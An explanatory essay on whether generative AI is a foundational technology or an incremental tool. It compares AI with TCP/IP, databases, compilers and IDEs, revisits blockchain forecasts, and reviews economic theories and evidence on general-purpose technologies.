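# Is General-Purpose AI a Foundational Technology or an Incremental Tool?

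## What the comparison with TCP/IP, Linux, Postgres, compilers and IDEs asks

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or actions on request. The main kind is the large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. People who work with software disagree about what sort of technology generative AI is, and they tend to argue by comparison. Some compare it to TCP/IP, Linux and Postgres, on which other people build their products. They mean that it is a foundational technology, which many other products and institutions need in order to work, or soon will. Others compare it to compilers and IDEs, which help people make products faster. They usually mean that it is an incremental tool, which makes an existing activity cheaper or faster without becoming the base for new kinds of product.

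Economists have an overlapping dispute about whether AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. Roughly, this means that most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it makes its users more inventive. The alternative is that AI is an innovation whose gains end once everyone has adopted it.

### One order through five pieces of software

Suppose a customer opens a web shop on a phone, puts a pair of boots in the basket and presses "pay".

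TCP/IP, a set of protocols (agreed rules for exchanging data), gets the order from the phone to the shop. The phone cuts the order into small packets and puts the shop's address on each. The machines along the way use the Internet Protocol (IP) to pass each packet towards that address, not always by the same route. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), the shop's computer acknowledges the packets that arrive and puts them back in order, and the phone resends any that get lost.

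The shop's computer runs Linux, an operating system. Linux divides the machine's processor time, memory, disk and network connection among the programs on it, so the people who write those programs don't have to deal with the hardware. Code inside Linux also carries out the TCP/IP rules at this end, reassembling the order and handing it to the shop's program.

That program then uses Postgres, a database that stores and retrieves records, to record the order and take one pair of boots off the stock. Postgres handles the two changes as a single transaction, so either both happen or neither does, even if the power fails halfway through. If two customers try to buy the last pair at the same moment, only one of them gets it.

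The compiler ran days or weeks earlier, translating the shop's program from the text its programmers wrote into instructions a processor can execute. (This assumes they chose a language such as Go, which is fully translated beforehand. Some languages leave part of the translation until the program runs.) The programmers wrote the text in an IDE, or integrated development environment, which combines an editor with tools that complete half-typed names, mark errors and let a programmer step through the code line by line to find a fault.

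So when the customer pays, TCP/IP, Linux and Postgres are running, but the compiler and the IDE are not. If any of the first three fails, the sale fails. If somebody deletes the compiler and the IDE from all the shop's computers, the boots still ship, and the shop has a problem only when it wants to change its checkout page.

### The engineering question and the economic question

Engineers distinguish run-time dependencies such as Postgres, which a finished product needs whenever it runs, from build-time tools such as IDEs, which people use only while making the product. The test is whether the finished product still works once the technology is removed.

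For generative AI, the result of that test depends on the use. A programmer at the shop may ask a language model to write the code for the checkout page. The model is a build-time tool in this case, and the page will work without it. The same shop may also put an assistant on its site that sends each customer's question to the same model and shows the reply. That assistant would stop working without the model. Settling the engineering question therefore requires looking at what people have made with the model, and how much of that would stop working without it, rather than inspecting the model itself.

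The economic question is whether a technology keeps generating growth or gives a gain that ends when adoption is complete. Consider a hypothetical economy that would grow by 2% a year without the new technology. If the technology raises output by 10% over ten years, as firms adopt it, and then adds nothing more, growth runs at just under 3% for a decade and falls back to 2%. After twenty years the economy is 63% larger than at the start. If the technology instead keeps adding at the same pace through the second decade, because it keeps improving and users keep finding new uses for it, the economy ends up 80% larger. Growth is identical in both cases for the first ten years, which makes them hard to tell apart early on.

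It is tempting to think that the two questions have the same answer, with run-time dependencies on the side of lasting growth and build-time tools on the side of the passing gain. They can come apart:

| Technology | Must it be running for the sale? | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP | Yes | Very large: online businesses of every kind rely on it, and many could not have existed before it |
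| Postgres | Yes | Modest for this one product: the shop could move to another database |
| Compiler | No | Very large: most software passes through one, and much of it would have been too costly to write by hand |
| IDE | No | Modest: it saves programmers' time, and they can work without it |

The compiler shows that a build-time tool can be more than a minor one. Compilers let people write programs in something closer to algebra and English than to numbered machine instructions, which made it practical to write programs that few would have attempted before. Linux and Postgres are among them. Their developers wrote both mainly in C, and a compiler translates that code into instructions a computer can run.

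Postgres is an awkward case for the opposite reason. The shop cannot sell boots without its database, but it could move its records to a competing one such as MySQL. The move would take time and be stressful, but customers would not notice. Hardly any business, however, could give up databases altogether. Talk about AI has the same ambiguity, because a firm may depend heavily on language models but hardly at all on any one company's model.

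### What became of blockchain, the "foundational" technology of 2017

*The Truth About Blockchain* (Iansiti and Lakhani, 2017) used a comparison with TCP/IP to classify blockchain when it was still a young technology. A blockchain, the technology behind the digital currency bitcoin, is a ledger of transactions that many parties hold in identical copies, so that no bank or registry has to keep the master version. Iansiti and Lakhani called it foundational, meaning that it had "the potential to create new foundations for our economic and social systems" and would need decades to do so. They denied that it was "disruptive", a word they reserved for technologies that attack an existing business model with a cheaper solution and can overtake established firms quickly.

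That definition is looser than the engineering one. It concerns potential, so a technology can meet it before anyone has built anything on it.

TCP/IP was their model. Earlier networks had reserved a connection between two parties for the length of an exchange, over lines that telephone companies had spent billions to lay. TCP/IP let packets from everyone share an open network with no central owner. Its uses, in Iansiti and Lakhani's account, then arrived in an order that depended on how novel they were and on how many different parties had to cooperate. E-mail among researchers on ARPAnet, the US Defense Department's forerunner of the internet, asked little on either count. Internal company networks were more novel, but a single firm could set one up. Amazon's online bookshop replaced a familiar service and needed the general public to join in. Skype was both new and dependent on very many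 users. The whole passage took more than 30 years. (The real history was less neat, since ARPAnet's e-mail ran on an older protocol until 1983.)

"The Truth About Blockchain" (2017) compared blockchain to TCP/IP when it was used mainly for e-mail. Both were open, volunteers maintained the core software of both, and each had first caught on in a small, enthusiastic community. In its forecast, private ledgers among banks would come next, then currencies and other replacements for existing systems, and finally self-executing contracts, which might leave lawyers and brokers with much less to do. The paper also warned against hype, put the last phase at least a decade away, and reported that when the MIT Bitcoin Club offered each of 4,494 undergraduates $100 in bitcoin, 30% did not sign up.

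Nearly ten years later, little of the economy depends on blockchain. In a survey of 653 companies by the German industry association Bitkom (2023), 54% called it an important technology for the future, but 5% used it. The ifo Institute's survey the following year found that blockchain was not an issue at all for about 73% of companies (*Blockchain Technology in Use or Planned at 7.2% of Companies in Germany*, 2024). Supply chains had been one of the promising early uses. In 2018, the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain platform for shipping documents. By Maersk's account the platform itself worked, but the company gave it up four years later because "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved", as Gronholt-Pedersen reported in *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform* (2022).

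Blockchains record up to $35 trillion a year in transactions with stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers tie their value to a currency such as the dollar, but most of that is trading, internal transfers and automated activity rather than payments. McKinsey's *Stablecoins find their niche* puts actual payments in 2025 at $390 billion, or 0.02% of the world total. The percentage depends on what one counts as a payment. The same $390 billion is about 0.2% of the $200 trillion global market that the consultancy BCG uses. Both firms find rapid growth from this low base.

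The forecast has done best in finance. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC) is the central institution that processes American securities trades after buyer and seller have agreed on them. In July 2026, more than 30 firms took part in real trades with blockchain tokens that represented securities in its custody, according to DTCC (2026). The regular service opened on 28 October with 20 participants, including Citi and JP Morgan, as reported in Global Custodian's *DTCC launches tokenisation service for DTC-custodied securities*. Iansiti and Lakhani had imagined a ledger that made third-party intermediaries unnecessary, but an intermediary runs this one. PYMNTS's *This Week in Stablecoins* (2026) describes a general pattern of regulated institutions adopting components of blockchain without adopting decentralized finance.

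Iansiti and Lakhani were right about where blockchain would take hold and what would hold it back. Whether it is foundational remains open, because their forecast spans decades and ten years is too short to disprove it, which also made the label hard to use. The parallels with TCP/IP were real, but they concerned how people maintained the technology and who adopted it first, and readers could not tell from either whether others would build on it. It is just as easy to underestimate a foundational technology. Telecommunications companies were sceptical of TCP/IP, and few people imagined that it could carry reliable voice and video. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2017), discussing the same article, observed that foundational and disruptive innovations are hard to tell apart early on, since both begin as a cheaper way of doing something simple.

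The case for calling AI foundational is less speculative than the case for blockchain was in 2017, because business use of AI has already grown. In 2022, 0.7% of Canadian enterprises used blockchain and 3.1% used AI of any kind (Statistics Canada, 2023). By the second quarter of 2026, 19.2% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or deliver services, according to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026). The two surveys differ in method, so the rise is only approximate. Wide use alone would not establish that AI is foundational, since spreadsheets are widely used too.

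### The positions, and what depends on the answer

Some people regard generative AI as a general-purpose technology and expect it to spread through most industries, keep improving, and lead its users to inventions of their own. The 2024 editorial *Transforming perspectives* takes a similar view, calling AI a "foundational technology" and disagreeing with a colleague who had compared it to a scientific calculator. Others regard generative AI as a programming tool, one more step in a long series that has made computers easier to instruct. Hardcore Software's *232. From Typewriters to Transformers* similarly places it in a line with the word processor. A third group thinks neither category fits. Battelle Media's *Product, Platform, Interface, Medium, Language* (2026) gives some idea of why by listing possible categories that range from utility to operating system to medium.

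According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the belief that AI is unprecedented has shaped technology investment, government policy and economic expectations, whether or not the belief is true.

Calling AI foundational doesn't by itself tell investors who will profit from it. Nobody owns TCP/IP, and the fortunes went to companies such as Amazon, eBay and Google, which built on top of it. A lender to a company that trains AI models therefore needs to know whether other products will be built on those models and whether those products could switch to a rival's. DTCC's design shows how a customer can keep the option to switch. It began with two blockchain networks and plans to add others in 2027. In EconoTimes' *Campbell Says DTCC's Multichain Plan Favors Blockchain Over Bitcoin* (2026), the consultant Austin Campbell reads this as a way to keep bargaining power, since the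 clearinghouse could move its business if one provider raised its fees. A firm whose products use a language model all day has the same reason to keep a second supplier ready.

Governments' choices depend on how institutions use AI models. If hospitals and banks come to need a running model to operate, an outage at one AI company is a public emergency, and regulators have grounds to supervise that company somewhat as they supervise a clearinghouse or a power grid. If models mainly help programmers write the hospital's software, an outage delays the next release, and jobs and training are more pressing policy concerns.

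Growth forecasts depend on the economic answer. If a finance ministry in the invented economy above extended the trend from ten good years, but the gain had run out, it would overstate output in year twenty by a tenth. Its tax revenue would fall short by roughly the same proportion, and it would have based its pension promises on the higher figure.

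## How economists define a general-purpose technology

Most economists who call something a general-purpose technology rely on a definition from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992). *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, sets out three criteria and models their consequences. Other economists have since added criteria, and some have included growth in the definition, which changes what counts as evidence.

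### Three criteria

The first criterion is pervasiveness, which means that firms in many sectors use the technology as an input. The second is room to keep improving. The third is what Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call innovational complementarities, meaning that as the technology improves, research and development becomes more productive in the sectors that use it. For example, a faster microprocessor makes it worthwhile for a computer maker to spend more on designing its next computer, because a good design can now do more, whereas a cheaper steel case only saves the company money.

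In this account, a technology becomes pervasive by performing a generic function that many products need, even products from otherwise unrelated industries. The steam engine provided rotary motion, which can drive a loom, a lathe or a mill. Semiconductors provide binary logic. Circuits that switch between two states can represent numbers, text or instructions, so the same kind of chip can add up a bill or time the spark in a car engine. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg trace the transistor from hearing aids to radios, and then to television sets and computers. Later uses included new products, such as CT scanners and camcorders, and existing ones, such as cars and aircraft, which manufacturers changed gradually as they added more chips.

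A technology's generic function isn't always obvious. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey point out that early steam engines produced back-and-forth rather than rotary motion, and that people had known for centuries how to convert one into the other. One could equally say that the engine's function was to supply power anywhere, whereas a water wheel needed a river. The paper leaves generic function out of its definition, partly to avoid such arguments.

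### The supplier and its users

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model has one supplier of the general-purpose technology, such as a maker of microprocessors, and many application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology and innovate on top of it. The supplier chooses the quality of its product, z, and charges a price, w. For a microprocessor, z would include the clock speed and the number of transistors. Each application sector chooses its own level of technology, T. For makers of personal computers, T would include the effective speed of the finished machine.

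A sector's payoff before research costs, π(w, z, T), rises with z and T and falls with w. Reaching level T costs the sector C(T). The firms in the sector take w and z as given and choose the T that makes π(w, z, T) − C(T) as large as possible, so they stop where one more step would cost as much as it brings in. Innovational complementarity is an assumption about the cross-derivative of the payoff:

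∂²π / ∂z∂T > 0

A sector gains more from further improving its own technology, T, when the quality of the input, z, is higher. It therefore raises T when z rises.

The supplier earns w minus its production cost on every unit it sells. It adds up the demand from all sectors, takes each sector's T as given, and chooses z. The model assumes that the complementarity carries over into demand, so a sector with a higher T buys more when z goes up. Progress in any sector therefore gives the supplier a reason to improve its product. A higher z or a lower w also brings in sectors for which the technology was not worth buying before.

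Each side's progress thus encourages the other's, but neither side receives the full benefit of its own. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg distinguish two externalities, or effects on others that a decision maker has no reason to count. The vertical externality is between the supplier and a user. If a computer maker designs a better machine, the chip maker sells more chips, but the computer maker has no reason to count the chip maker's extra profit. The same is true in reverse. Economists have long known that inventors capture only part of the value of their inventions. Here both sides have that problem, and when one innovates too little, the other has less reason to innovate.

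The horizontal externality is between the sectors that use the technology. Car makers benefit when computer makers demand better chips, because the chips improve for everybody. No sector takes this benefit to others into account when it decides how much to spend on its own research. An unusually demanding customer can therefore help many others. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department ordered electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could then make, and took on part of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Two private companies, the Bell System and IBM, helped advance chip technology in a similar way, as the railways did for steel in the nineteenth century.

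Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove that the technology's quality, z, and every sector's technology level, T, are lower in the market outcome than would be best for society. The market may also leave out some sectors that should use the technology. The proof assumes that the supplier gains no more from a small improvement in quality than the users do combined. They consider this plausible, though it need not hold in every market.

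### An illustration with two sectors

A hypothetical example shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose two application sectors each produce a surplus of z + T + zT. The term zT is the innovational complementarity, since it makes each unit of T worth more when z is high. Each sector keeps half its surplus and the supplier gets the other half, a simple stand-in for the price w. Reaching level T costs a sector T²/2, and reaching quality z costs the supplier 2z².

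One more unit of T earns a sector (1 + z)/2 and costs T, so the sector chooses T = (1 + z)/2. One more unit of z earns the supplier (1 + T)/2 from each of the two sectors, or 1 + T in total, and costs 4z, so the supplier chooses z = (1 + T)/4. Both conditions hold only when z is about 0.43 and T is about 0.71.

A planner who counted the whole surplus would set T = 1 + z and z = (1 + T)/2, which gives z = 2 and T = 3. The market would not stay at these levels. Suppose it starts there and the two sides adjust in turn. With z at 2, a sector that keeps half of its surplus cuts T from 3 to 1.5. The supplier now faces less advanced customers and cuts z to 0.63. The sectors then cut T to 0.81, the supplier cuts z to 0.45, and so on until they reach the market outcome.

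| Case | z | T | Surplus minus all research costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sectors, market | 0.43 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| Two sectors, optimum | 2 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Two sectors without the zT term, market | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Two sectors without the zT term, optimum | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three sectors, market | 0.69 | 0.85 | 4.3 |

Without the zT term, the market reaches exactly half of the optimum on both sides. This shortfall comes only from sharing the gains, since neither side's decision depends on the other's. With the term, the market reaches less than a quarter of the optimum on both sides.

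The three-sector case shows the horizontal externality. The newcomer's demand leads the supplier to raise z from 0.43 to 0.69, which leads the two original sectors to raise their own T. Each original sector's net gain rises from 0.47 to 0.70, although neither has paid the newcomer to join. The numbers are invented, but changing them would affect only the size of these effects, not their direction.

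### Why a better price does not solve the problem

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argue that no single price can give both the supplier and its users the right incentive, so they reject the explanation that the supplier simply charges too much. If the supplier sells at cost, users keep the whole benefit of their own innovations, but the supplier earns nothing from improving its product. If the supplier could charge each user the full value of the technology, users would have no reason to innovate. In the two-sector illustration, both extremes produce a smaller total net gain than the equal split. Letting the sectors keep everything gives z = 0 and T = 1, with a net gain of 1, while giving everything to the supplier yields z = 0.5 and T = 0, with a net gain of 0.5.

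This matters for policy on intellectual property and competition. Stronger patents for chip makers, for example, would increase their incentive to innovate but reduce the incentive for everyone who buys their chips. Whether the policy helps depends on both effects.

A binding contract could help by setting how far the supplier and a user will each develop their technology. Suppose the supplier and one of the two sectors choose their levels jointly to maximise their combined profit. Quality z rises from 0.43 to 1, and the contracting sector's T rises to 2. The sector outside the contract raises its T to 1, and its net gain more than doubles, so each sector would prefer that another sign the contract. Contracts about future technology are also hard to enforce. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg mention looser arrangements, such as alliances, consortia and committees that set technical standards, but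 expect these to solve only part of the problem.

Nobody charges for TCP/IP, and in the model a price of zero would leave nobody with a reason to improve the protocols. In practice, the US Defense Department's research agency paid for the first deployment of the network, and since 1986 engineers have worked on the protocols in the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards organisation that anyone can join. Equipment makers, network operators and application developers all send people to its meetings. *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet* (Simcoe, 2015) suggests that such organisations may let the makers of a general-purpose technology and its users take account of both externalities.

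So far this explains why innovation is "too little". Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's phrase is "too little, too late", and the lateness comes from forecasting. In a second version of their model, the supplier and the users take turns, each developing a new generation of its product in response to the other's last one. The better each side can foresee what the other will do, the higher z and T are at every step. If they can foresee nothing, they end up at the outcome of the one-period model. Makers of personal computers in the early 1990s, for example, expected Intel's next microprocessor in late 1992, with about two million transistors and at least twice the performance of the current one. That let them do some of their design work in advance, though not the part that required testing the actual chip. (Intel released it in March 1993 as the Pentium, with about 3.1 million transistors.)

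An invention's value is much harder to forecast when it depends on another invention that does not exist yet. Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, considers an inventor whose product would be worth more combined with somebody else's. The inventor expects to gain the value of the product alone, plus a share of the joint value multiplied by k, the probability of finding a suitable partner invention. If inventors in one industry know little about another, k is low and some worthwhile inventions never get made. Once even a crude product is on the market, people in other industries can see what it does, and k rises. A general-purpose technology may therefore need to be on sale for a while before anyone can identify its uses.

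Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also suggest how one might test all this against productivity data. Ordinary growth accounting adds up a country's spending on research. In their equation, productivity growth depends on the supplier's research, the users' research and, separately, the product of the two:

growth = a + b × (supplier's research) + c × (users' research) + g × (supplier's research × users' research)

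The coefficient g measures how strongly the two kinds of research reinforce each other. They expect it to be high early in the life of a general-purpose technology and to shrink later, when the technology would cease to be an engine of growth. So even a general-purpose technology does not raise growth for ever, but its gains continue for longer than those of an innovation with a one-off gain because users keep inventing.

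### Six characteristics, and a dispute over substitutes

Bekar and colleagues identify a general-purpose technology by six characteristics:

1. It and the technologies that support it improve one another. Engineers use computers to design chips, for instance, and the chips go into better computers.
2. It enables many other inventions that would have been impossible or too expensive without it. Electricity helped to make the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible.
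3. Some of the things it enables transform the economy, and very often society and politics. Social media, which depend on computers and networks, have changed how politicians and voters communicate.
4. It has no close substitutes. In many or most of its applications no other combination of technologies would do, and the application would not work without it.
5. It has a wide array of applications, because it has many uses or because much of the economy needs its one use.
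6. It starts out crude and becomes more complex. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but nobody can name the year in which it became one.

A technology must be widely adopted to count as general-purpose. Hydrogen fuel cells have many of the other properties, but engineers have not made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt.

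The fourth characteristic is close to the engineer's test for a run-time dependency, which is whether the product still works without the technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three criteria include no similar test. A technology could meet all three even if its users had a tolerable alternative, so whether a general-purpose technology must also be foundational depends partly on which definition one uses.

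Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject the fourth characteristic, arguing that almost every general-purpose technology has substitutes, even if these do not perform every function equally well. They cite electricity, which competed hard with gas for British households in the 1930s. They prefer a list that includes scope for improvement, variety of uses and complementarity with other technologies, and that requires the technology to make other inputs, such as labour, more productive.

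Gas is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because Bekar and colleagues ask only whether a technology has close substitutes in "many or most" applications. A household could cook with gas but not run a radio on it. They propose a thought experiment in which electricity disappears and everyone switches to the next best thing. Semaphore and fast mail could replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet or the electron microscope. The number of technologies lost gives a rough measure of how general-purpose electricity has become. By that measure, electricity was less general-purpose in the 1930s, when more of its uses had substitutes. Early substitutes are therefore weak evidence about how general-purpose a technology will become.

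### A broad and a narrow definition

Bekar and colleagues condense their list into two definitions. Both require a technology to become more efficient and useful over time, and to enable "a cascade of further inventions and innovations" in many other sectors. The narrow definition also requires it to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broad one instead requires it to be widely used across most of the economy, even if it has a single use.

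The broad definition includes the printing press, the railway and the three-masted sailing ship. The ship mainly moved people and goods, but it made worldwide trade possible, and the size and risk of that trade led merchants to develop joint-stock companies and marine insurance. Bekar and colleagues prefer the broad definition because a very restrictive one would allow at most one general-purpose technology in each period, and economists could not study how several interact.

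Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, an earlier book by the same three economists, objected to the ships and printing presses. Electric power and microprocessors go directly into the production of many other goods, whereas a printing press only reproduces information. It has one output, which people then put to many uses. In Mokyr's view the book confuses inputs that have many uses with outputs that have many uses. The objection is fair as far as the word "general-purpose" goes. It is less damaging to the economics, because an output with many uses can still make its users more inventive. (Some historians go further and doubt that the category is useful at all.)

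### The laser, and whether growth belongs in the definition

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) reserve the term for new ways of making and inventing things that have a "protracted aggregate impact". Their definition therefore requires a lasting effect on the whole economy. They name electricity and information technology as probably the two most important cases so far.

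In the working-paper version, Jovanovic and Rousseau use the three criteria to compare electricity and information technology, with measures such as the share of each industry's equipment that uses the technology, the fall in its price, and the number of patents and trademarks. Electricity was more pervasive. Information technology did better on improvement, with a price that fell at least 100 times as fast, and on new inventions. They observe that most technologies have all three properties to some extent, so general-purpose technologies can differ from the rest only in degree. Bekar and colleagues agree.

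The two camps disagree about whether the laser is a general-purpose technology. Astronomers, hospitals and supermarket checkouts use lasers, and many things could not exist without them. Bekar and colleagues conclude that the laser qualifies, even though it caused none of the upheaval in the wider economy that most other general-purpose technologies did. They attribute the lack of upheaval to lasers fitting into existing factories, shops and hospitals, so that nobody had to reorganise much to use them.

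Defining general-purpose technologies by their characteristics lets economists use the laser to study when such technologies change the whole economy and when they don't. A definition that requires a lasting aggregate effect rules out that study by excluding the laser. Bekar and colleagues compare this requirement with older growth models, which defined technology so that any advance had to raise productivity at once. Economists could not use those models to study periods when technology advanced but productivity didn't rise.

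*A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998) models an economy in which each new general-purpose technology leads firms to invest in the complementary inputs it needs. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, and growth picks up only once enough of those inputs exist. Keeping these predictions separate from the definition of a general-purpose technology allows evidence to count against them. Bekar and colleagues criticise early models of this type for assuming that general-purpose technologies arrive one at a time and that everybody recognises them immediately. In later models without those assumptions, a general-purpose technology need not cause either a slump or a surge.

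However, defining the term by characteristics is of limited use for forecasting growth. A finance ministry that learns that generative AI has all six characteristics still does not know whether to expect faster growth, because the laser has them too. The ministry could answer that question using Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition, but only after the growth had shown up in the statistics, which is too late for a forecast.

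It is also hard to show that a technology lacks these characteristics. Bekar and colleagues argue that finding all six shows that a technology is general-purpose, but that failing to find them usually proves little, since further research might reveal them. They make an exception for technologies whose uses one can list completely, such as the felt-tipped pen. This approach is reasonable for historians with centuries of records, but when a technology is only a few years old, supporters can always reply that the missing characteristics will appear later.

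### TCP/IP and the IDE

Simcoe calls the internet arguably a leading contemporary example of a general-purpose technology, and TCP/IP easily meets most of the six characteristics. It improves together with the routers, cables and wireless links that carry its packets. It has enabled inventions such as the World Wide Web and the web browser. Bresnahan (2015), in *Comment on "Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet"*, stresses that their inventors needed nobody's permission, because the rules for connecting to the layers below were open to all. Some later inventions, such as social media and online shopping, have changed politics and retail.

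TCP/IP also started small, and for its first two decades or so the internet mostly connected technical users in military and academic laboratories. Simcoe counted the documents published by the internet's standards bodies and found a burst in the early 1970s, a lull of almost fifteen years, and steady growth from about 1990. Simcoe thinks, and Bresnahan agrees, that new commercial uses led engineers to improve the underlying technology, which is how the 1992 model predicts a supplier will respond when its users advance.

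The absence of close substitutes is harder to establish. TCP/IP once had rivals, including the OSI family of protocols, and Bresnahan describes the internet as the winner of "a multiway race". Another protocol could probably have carried the same traffic. TCP/IP passes the test today, but as much because everyone else uses it as because of its design. Even replacing one version with another is slow. Simcoe wrote in 2015 that engineers had promoted a new version of the Internet Protocol, designed in the 1990s, with little success. Its use has grown a good deal since then, but the old version still runs beside it.

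TCP/IP may also not be the right unit to classify. It has one use, moving data between machines, so like ships and railways it clearly qualifies only under the broad definition. Bekar and colleagues warn against picking out a single artefact, because a general-purpose technology is an evolving body of knowledge with many parts. By that reasoning, it is safer to call TCP/IP an essential part of a general-purpose technology, the internet, than to call it one by itself.

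The IDE fits the definition much less well. It has improved greatly since the first versions, it works with compilers and other programming tools, and programmers use it to write software for almost every industry. But it is hard to name an important program that could not have existed without one. A programmer can write the same code in a plain text editor and run the compiler and debugger separately, as many still do by choice. The IDE therefore fails the test of having no close substitutes, which Bekar and colleagues also use to rule out the felt-tipped pen.

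Even without that test, which Cave and colleagues drop, the IDE would not qualify as a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues note that many ordinary technologies enable further inventions without enabling anything that transforms society. The large changes brought about by software owe much to computers, networks and programming languages, and would probably have happened without the IDE, though somewhat later.

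## Whether the category holds up in economic history

Economists who disagree about how to define the category agree that it exists, but some economic historians doubt that it does. Alexander Field set out their case in 2011, asking whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough that grouping them together can tell us anything about the next technology.

### Field's objections and the replies

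Field thought that the category was wrong to separate technologies by how many uses they have. A single-purpose invention like the cotton gin, which pulls cotton fibres away from the seeds, can greatly increase total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The felt-tipped pen has many uses but is only slightly better than earlier pens.

Field also found that economists disagree about what belongs in the category. *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, by Ristuccia and Solomou, reports that only steam, electricity and some form of computing appeared in every one of eleven published lists. Field also disputed some of the history, arguing that the steam turbine, rather than the dynamo, made commercial electric power possible. Economists often treat the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, as the invention that began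 electrification, but Field replied that engineers had been developing dynamos for decades.

Bekar and colleagues answer each of these points. They can easily exclude the pen because it has close substitutes. They concede that their earlier book seemed to put too much weight on one machine, the dynamo, and one date, 1867. Because they define a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge, they can also count alternators, transformers and transmission lines as parts of electricity. That reply is fair, but it leaves electricity without a clear beginning or boundary. Jovanovic and Rousseau, for instance, date the electrical era from 1894 to 1930, although many later inventions also depended on electricity. Any estimate of electricity's effect therefore depends partly on the dates and boundary the researcher chooses.

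Bekar and colleagues accept the cotton gin objection. They say that nothing in the theory stops an ordinary technology from having effects as large as a general-purpose one. The label is therefore a poor guide to importance. Ristuccia and Solomou complain that the theory emphasizes how widely a technology spreads and neglects how much it improves each use and how quickly it spreads. For example, an invention that cuts costs by 20% in a single industry accounting for 5% of the economy's costs saves 1% of the total, five times as much as one that cuts costs by 0.2% in every industry.

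To argue that the histories are similar enough to form a category, Bekar and colleagues compare it with the way economists sort markets into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive industries. Those classes are useful even though no exact number of firms separates them. The comparison only partly supports their case, because economists can use market classes to predict things, such as a monopolist charging more than competing firms would, while membership of the class of general-purpose technologies predicts much less, as the laser shows. In computer simulations of a growth model by two of the three economists, Carlaw and Lipsey, several such technologies overlapped and their effects on growth usually cancelled out. Growth did decline when the modellers allowed no new ones to arrive, and it recovered when they let arrivals resume. These results concern a long succession of technologies, so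 they are little help in answering a question about one of them.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, point out a more practical similarity. Users have to make complementary innovations, such as new products and ways of working, before they profit, and firms that can do this cheaply adopt first. The technologies differ in what they are good for. Steam supplied power, while the internet made communication cheaper. Data on 86,879 American business establishments in 2000 show that adoption depended both on how easily users could make these innovations and on what the internet was good for. Establishments in large cities, where expertise is easier to find, were more likely to have installed complex internet systems to run their business. E-mail and web browsing, which need little expertise, were somewhat more common in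 smaller places, which had more to gain from cheap contact with the outside world. Someone who knew only that the internet was a general-purpose technology might have expected large cities to lead in both kinds of use.

### Testing electricity with patents

In 2004, Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tried to settle the matter with data on patent citations. They chose electricity, which almost everybody had regarded as a clear case. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, since it cannot claim what they already cover. If inventors in many fields cite a patent, it has presumably been useful in those fields.

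The usual measure of this is an index of generality:

G = 1 − Σ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of citations to a patent that come from field j. If a patent receives ten citations, all from one field, G is 0. If two come from each of five fields, G is 0.8.

Moser and Nicholas sorted American patents from the 1920s that belonged to publicly traded companies into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other patents, then counted how often patents from 1976 to 2002 cited them. The electrical patents were more original, in that they cited fewer earlier patents. But they later received fewer citations each, from a narrower range of industries, and those citations came sooner after the patents were granted. Only two of the ten most general patents were electrical. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not qualify as a general-purpose technology, and that chemistry met the criteria at least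 as well.

*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön, 2007) replies that nobody needs to cite knowledge once it is general enough. The inventor of a new washing machine relies completely on electricity but has no reason to cite a patent from the 1880s. Bekar and colleagues add that many of the changes electricity brought were never patented, including much of the redesign of factories around electric motors. The patent study also left out computers and communications, two of electricity's largest uses, for lack of data.

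So Moser and Nicholas showed that one decade's electrical patents were not cited unusually broadly half a century later, not how much of the economy ran on electricity. But their critics' defence also makes low citation counts ambiguous. If citations become rarer when a technology is everywhere, both a very important technology and an unimportant one would have a low count. Bekar and colleagues accept patents as a minimum estimate of what a technology has made possible, so patents can support its claim to be general-purpose but never refute it. Petralia (2018) considers the evidence inconclusive because either no technology meets the theoretical criteria or the measures are unsuitable.

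Kander and colleagues preferred to look for economic effects. They compared electricity use with energy productivity, or output per unit of energy, in four Swedish sectors: chemicals and machinery from 1936 to 1987, and metals and railways from 1915 to 1987. They tested for cointegration, in which two series may each wander but never drift far apart for long.

A factory that switches from coal to electricity seems to save energy partly because the losses now happen at the power station. To correct for this, Kander and colleagues recalculated each sector's energy use as if it had burned the fuel needed to generate its own electricity. They still found gains from electrification in the branches that used electricity for many purposes. This is better evidence of economic benefit than a citation count, though it measures energy use, not output per worker. Sweden also had plentiful hydroelectric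 power, so other countries may not have gained as much.

### A search through three million patents

In *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*, Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) searched for general-purpose technologies (GPTs) among about three million American patents from 1967 to 1999, rather than testing a known candidate. They kept the 780 most cited patents, each with more than three times as many citations as the patent at the 99th percentile. Together, these 780 had received 159,822 citations by 2002.

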